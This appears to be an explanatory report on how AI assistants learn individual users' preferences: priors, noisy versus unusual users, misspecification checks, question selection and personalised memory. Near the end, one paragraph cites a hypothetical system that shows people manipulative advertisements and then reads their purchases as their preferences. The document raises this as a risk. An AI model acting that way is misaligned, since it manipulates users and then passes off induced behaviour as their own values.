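Language models also affect the evidence people leave about themselves. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to polish texts people had written before ChatGPT's release. The meaning changed little, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent across datasets and models. The fall was statistically significant in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results. In one of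 the other two, the variance rose by about a quarter, but the change was not significant.

If rewriting pulled every text toward the average by the same proportion, the most distinctive writers would change the most. A writer three standard deviations from the average would look like one at 2.1 after a 50 percent fall in variance, and like one at 2.7 after a 21 percent fall.

Sourati and colleagues then tested whether rewriting made it harder to infer an author's traits. They trained classifiers on original texts to predict age group, gender, political affiliation, personality, empathy and moral values. On the rewritten texts, the classifiers' scores fell by about 6 points on average but stayed above chance. The score for age fell most, from 0.351 to 0.260, when guessing would score 0.244. The classifiers also erred toward labelling authors as older, male or Democratic, and away from labelling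 them as highly empathetic.

An assistant that learned about its user from polished emails would have the same problem as these classifiers. The effect could also reach future training data. Since ChatGPT's release, the variance in writing complexity has declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Greater use of AI predicted later declines for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. These are correlations, so something else may have contributed.

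However, two people whose writing has become equally complex may still want very different answers. A request for bluntness would probably survive polishing, since polishing hardly changed the meaning of the texts. Polishing mainly removes indirect evidence of what someone wants, such as the blunt wording of the request.

### A group's average and a member's evidence

Most of these tests measure what a model assumes about a group. An assistant can also learn from the individual, so a wrong assumption about the group's average may do little lasting harm. Suppose two equally large groups have average *b* values of 0.25 and −0.25, and a user with *b* = 3 belongs to the first, blunter group. After four of the noisy signals from the earlier example, a model that knows the averages would on average estimate this user's *b* as 1.58. A model that swaps the averages would estimate 1.32, and one that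 ignores groups would estimate 1.5. After 44 signals, the first two estimates would differ by only 0.04.

Assuming that members of a group are all alike is much more harmful than getting the group's average wrong. If the model with reversed averages also assumed a standard deviation of only 0.25 within each group, its estimate would be −0.06 after four signals, slightly gentler than average, and still only 1.07 after 44. For unusual individuals, the Pew finding that synthetic respondents make some answers almost universal is therefore more worrying than errors in a group's average. The finding doesn't prove that the same models would be slow to learn from an individual's choices, because a model may fill in a survey differently from how it updates on evidence.

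In a separate test, reported in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four language models predicted individuals' answers to the US General Social Survey no better than a simple lookup based on demographics. On the World Values Survey, they were 13.9 to 21.8 points less accurate than the lookup. These results still concern simulated respondents, not users who correct a model through repeated choices.

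Demographic minorities and people with unusual preferences are also different groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of users and has an average *b* of 0.5, while everyone else has an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. About 7 percent of the minority and 2 percent of the others want very blunt answers (*b* above 2). Minority members are about three times as likely to want such answers, but three quarters of the users who want them are in the majority. Recruiting more raters from the minority would help a model learn about these users, but a developer who checked only demographic groups would overlook most of them.

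To find these users, researchers would have to sort people by their choices instead of their demographic traits. PRISM makes this possible, but it has only about six conversations per participant, so someone who chose carelessly can look as unusual as someone with rare tastes.

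## How a model can tell an unusual user from a noisy one

An assistant has to tell careless users from those with rare tastes before the conversation ends. A surprising choice may reflect an unusual value, but the person may also have clicked the wrong answer, misunderstood the question or let someone else use the keyboard.

Suppose one user in 1,000 has an unusual taste and picks the answer that suits it 90 percent of the time, while everyone else picks that answer only by mistake, 5 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that a user has the unusual taste is 2 percent after one such choice, 24 percent after two, and 85 percent after three. But some errors come in runs. If somebody else uses the account in one session out of 100 and picks that answer half the time, three such choices in one session are 1.7 times as likely to come from a visitor as from a user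 with the unusual taste. Choices made on other days would distinguish the visitor from the unusual user, but they wouldn't reveal a misunderstanding that the user repeats every day.

The model also learned the 5 percent figure from its training population. If its raters had made mistakes 20 percent of the time, it would need five surprising choices instead of three before unusual taste became the more likely explanation. Their mistakes would therefore increase the evidence needed from a careful user with unusual tastes.

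### Why choices alone can't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns those wants into actions. Even an observer who knew exactly what someone would do in every situation couldn't work out both parts, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

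The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and argue that this preference doesn't help. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and would act the same way regardless. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation also gives another of about the same length. For example, a user who picks the blunter answer four times in five may like blunt answers and slip occasionally, or may like gentle answers and usually choose the wrong one.

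They give a less absurd example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet, and two explanations fit her call. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and judge from his confident play that he will.

Both accounts of the blunt user predict 80 percent, so a model that only predicts choices doesn't need to decide between them. An assistant that writes answers does, because it should give a blunt answer if one account is right and a gentle answer if the other is. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they make mistakes, which no amount of observation can supply. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

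The assumptions can be fairly modest. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested both versions on simulated agents that had biases such as impatience or overconfidence and moved around a grid. Learning an agent's biases could reveal its goals more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was smaller than the accuracy lost by using a neural network to approximate the agent's planning.

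An assistant could simply use tasks with known goals to estimate how often a user makes mistakes. Almost everyone wants a correct sum, so a user who picks the wrong answer one time in 20 probably slips about that often elsewhere too. A bias can also help reveal what a person wants if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would move away from a hole whatever they wanted, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

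The assistant can also ask the user. An answer is also behaviour, so the assistant still has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it truthfully. That assumption seems safe for bluntness but is less safe for expert judgement, where Lin and colleagues found that adding people's stated criteria usually made a model's predictions worse.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

A Bayesian model with a fixed idea of noise becomes certain of the closest type of user it knows, however poor the fit. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make the fit part of what a robot learns. The robot assumes that a person with goals θ takes an action *u* with probability

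P(*u* | θ, β) = e^(−β*C*(*u*, θ)) / Σ e^(−β*C*(*u′*, θ))

*C* is the cost of an action for someone with those goals, and the sum runs over all the actions *u′* the person could have taken. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses low-cost actions. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the lowest-cost action. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer θ and β together. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's actions, and the robot can stop and ask.

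Suppose an assistant's model has only two features, bluntness and length, and the two answers in each pair differ by one unit on both. The best-fitting β for a feature is then the logarithm of the ratio of choices in its favour to choices against it. The table shows four users after 20 choices each.

| User | Choices | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|
| Wants blunt answers and is careful | Blunter answer 18 times | 2.2 |
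| Wants blunt answers and is careless | Blunter answer 14 times | 0.8 |
| Wants sources, which are unrelated to length | Blunter answer 10 times, longer answer 10 times | 0 |
| Wants sources, which usually make answers longer | Longer answer 15 times | 1.1 |

The third user is perfectly consistent about sources, but their choices look random under this model, and the low β shows the problem. The fourth user has the same taste but looks like someone who likes long answers and sometimes makes mistakes. By this measure, the model explains the fourth user better than the careless user.

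Bobu and colleagues found both patterns with a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct goal with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for, β was low for every goal. From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

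A low β can also mean that the model's definition of good behaviour is wrong. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured moving it down to table height immediately, so their natural movements looked like noise. The robot identified the goal clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

In a second study, 12 people physically corrected the robot while it moved. If a correction seemed inexplicable, the robot largely ignored it and kept its existing estimate. This significantly reduced errors when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and made no significant difference otherwise. The robot avoided learning the wrong lesson from those corrections, but it still didn't learn what the person wanted. It judged which corrections were inexplicable using values of β measured on earlier participants, so if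 someone moved unusually clumsily, the robot might ignore corrections it could have understood.

Letting β vary can also help the model fit a user who matches no type at a fixed noise level. The user who picked option A 95 percent of the time didn't match either of two types that picked it one third and two thirds of the time. If the model can raise β from 0.69 to 2.94, it treats that user as an unusually consistent member of the second type and predicts their choices correctly.

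A predictive check can find patterns that a single number like β misses. The model generates the choices it would expect if its description of the user were right, and compares some feature of them with the real choices. For example, the user who is blunt about code and gentle about health picked the blunter answer in 12 of 15 choices about code and 1 of 5 about health. Overall, this looks like a noisy person who picks the blunter answer 65 percent of the time. But such a person would pick it in at most 1 of 5 health choices only 5 percent of the time. If the user makes another 20 choices in the same proportions, the probability of at most 2 blunter answers in 10 health choices is only 0.5 percent. Random slips should not depend on the subject, so this pattern points to a preference that the model does not represent.

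Somebody has to decide which patterns to look for, because each additional check can produce false alarms. A model that ran 20 independent checks, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 18 percent of ordinary users. When a user's history is short, it may be impossible to check many patterns and still trust the result.

### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant that suspects it has misread someone can ask a question, and some questions are worth far more than others. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, choose questions by their expected information gain:

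gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the user's preferences were known)

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. The second separates preference from noise. An assistant trying to learn someone's taste in films may have no idea which ice cream they like, but knowing their taste in films perfectly would not make the answer any more predictable, so the gain from asking about ice cream is zero.

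In the running example, where one user in ten is blunt, watching a user choose between two answers gives 0.10 bits of information about whether they are blunt. Asking whether they want blunt answers gives about three times as much, 0.30 bits, if people reply correctly 95 percent of the time.

The method asks a language model for a varied list of hypotheses about the user, removes those that conflict with earlier answers, and gives equal weight to the rest. The language model then suggests questions, and the method asks the one with the highest gain. In 20 Questions, it guessed correctly 37.4 percentage points more often, on average, than the same language models did when they chose questions on their own. GPT-4o's success rate at guessing animals rose from 45 to 93 percent. The method also led to better-rated recommendations in a test with 200 simulated film fans, each asked five questions.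 In both tests, language models answered the questions, so the replies were probably tidier than those of real people.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tested a system on 150 simulated shopping tasks, each with ten products. The system treated every answer as either consistent or inconsistent with a product, so one mistaken answer would permanently eliminate the right product. BED-LLM, a later system, allows for noisy answers when it chooses a question. But it also discards any hypothesis that makes an earlier answer too improbable, so a serious mistake could still eliminate the correct hypothesis.

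The choice of question also depends on the prior. If only one user in 1,000 were blunt, asking about bluntness would give just 0.004 bits, and the assistant would probably ask about something else. If the prior gave blunt users no weight, the gain would be zero, so the method would assign no value to the one question that could reveal its mistake. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models by default put too much confidence in a few hypotheses. Asking the model for varied hypotheses and weighting them equally helps a rare user only if the model suggests that user's taste.

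### Using nearby preferences the model knows better

Sometimes a user's preference is clear but the model has had little training on it. For these cases, Mao and colleagues propose Robust Preference Selection, which generates answers for several nearby preferences and picks the best one. In the main tests, it used five preferences within 30 degrees of the user's. The angle represents the balance between helpfulness and length. The comparison method also generated five answers, all for the user's exact preference.

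Average win rates for a single model on a single dataset ranged from 52.0 to 65.4 percent. On one dataset, a model trained to follow explicit weightings had a win rate of 69 percent at 45 degrees, where length counts as much as helpfulness, and 55 percent at 10 degrees, which is much closer to the preferences in its training. On another dataset, one model reached 94 percent at 45 degrees. GPT-4o mini judged these comparisons, and human raters also preferred the method's answers on the one dataset they judged.

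Mao and colleagues prove that the method has a higher expected score if two assumptions hold: preferences closer to the training average produce better answers, and a small change of angle barely changes how good an answer is. The second assumption fails if a user has a strict limit, such as never wanting an answer longer than a page. The method also relies on a reward model to pick the winning candidate, and that model has to be accurate for preferences that were rare in training. Every candidate is a mixture of helpfulness and length, the only two qualities tested, so the method has no nearby preference to use for someone who cares about something else.

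### Updating weights on the user's own data

With enough data, a system can change its weights to suit one person. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an assistant's memory. The assistant can't keep every fact a user mentions, so a small model scores each new fact by how likely it is to be useful later. The scoring weights start from values learned on other users. If the assistant stores a fact and later uses it in an answer, the system adjusts the weights to favor keeping similar facts for this user.

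Ji and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversation histories for 20 users. The table shows, for the longer histories, the percentage of later uses of a fact for which the assistant still had it in memory.

| Facts the memory can hold | Store everything | Other users' data only | This user's data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20.2 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 25.2 |
| 800 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
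| 1,000 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 76.5 |

Other people's data helped most when the memory was small and feedback was scarce. With a larger memory, the user's own data added more. Using both was best in all three rows, but the results are averages, so they don't show what happened to the least typical users.

The theory addresses those users by assuming them away. It requires the new user's true weights to be within a distance ε of the starting weights, with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the total loss over *T* facts is then at most proportional to the smaller of

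*T*ε and (*d*√*T* + *md*) / κ

Here *d* is the number of features of a fact, *m* is how long the system waits to see whether a fact is useful, and κ is the probability that a useful fact shows its usefulness within that time. The first limit is lower for users near the population centre. The second grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per fact approaches zero as the system learns about the individual. The theorem requires ε to be small, and both limits depend on the assumption about distance, so neither is guaranteed for a user far from the centre.

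The assistant gets feedback only on the facts it keeps. Suppose most people never return to what they said about their dreams, but a new user does so constantly. If the starting weights score such facts low enough, the assistant discards them and never finds out that they would have been useful. The method adds a bonus for uncertainty so that the assistant will try some doubtful facts, but the size of the bonus depends partly on ε, so it may be too small for someone further from the pretraining users than the theory allows.

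Ji and colleagues update a simple linear scorer, not a language model. Training an adapter on one person's choices can move a language model's behaviour further, as it did for two of the experts in Lin and colleagues' study, but the adapter also learns from that person's mistakes and from anything someone else typed. Developers can limit this by keeping the updates small, which leaves the model closer to its prior.

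### When the prior should win

A good prior protects most people from errors, and in the earlier example of 1,000 users it prevented more mistakes than it caused. How readily a model should depart from its prior also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a blunt answer does three times as much good for a user who wants it as harm to one who doesn't, the assistant should be blunt once the probability that the user wants bluntness passes 25 percent. That probability rises to 31 percent after the user chooses a blunter answer once. If a mistake would do 999 times as much harm as a correct guess does good, the assistant needs to be 99.9 percent sure.

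The prior also offers some protection against manipulation by the system. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. A model that quickly accepts whatever its user does as evidence of their values can infer a preference from behaviour it influenced. Better evidence comes from how the user behaved before the system had any influence and, to some extent, from what similar people want when nobody is pressuring them.

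Harmful requests are a special case because users may fake the evidence. Someone planning to misuse dangerous information can give the same professional reason for wanting it as an honest researcher. If both are equally likely to give that reason, then by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that the user is honest, however often the user repeats it. Developers then have a good reason to set a limit that no statement in the conversation can override, or to require evidence that is harder to fake.

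These protections require atypical people to disclose more about themselves. To be certain that a user belongs to a particular kind, a model needs log₂(1 / share) bits of information about them, where share is the proportion of users who are of that kind. That is 0.15 bits for a member of a 90 percent majority and 10 bits for someone who is one in 1,000. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person on Earth, so the unusual user discloses nearly a third of the information needed to identify them to get answers that the typical user gets by disclosing almost nothing. Some of that information may be sensitive, such as a disability or a religious belief that explains an otherwise odd request.

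Unusual users may also have to answer more questions. If the assistant in the first example asks for confirmation whenever a user chooses the surprising answer, it will interrupt the unusual user 18 times as often as anyone else until it learns their taste. A person who is asked this often may reasonably stop answering, and the model will then have even less evidence about people like them.

The arguments about harm and manipulation don't justify the same caution about ordinary tastes. If someone asks for blunt answers, the assistant can try one, and the user can easily change their mind. A clear request like this should almost immediately outweigh the prior, even if the prior is based on a long record of other people's choices. The assistant should also remember the request. A memory system trained on typical users might discard it as a fact that seldom matters, and the user would have to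 repeat it in the next conversation.
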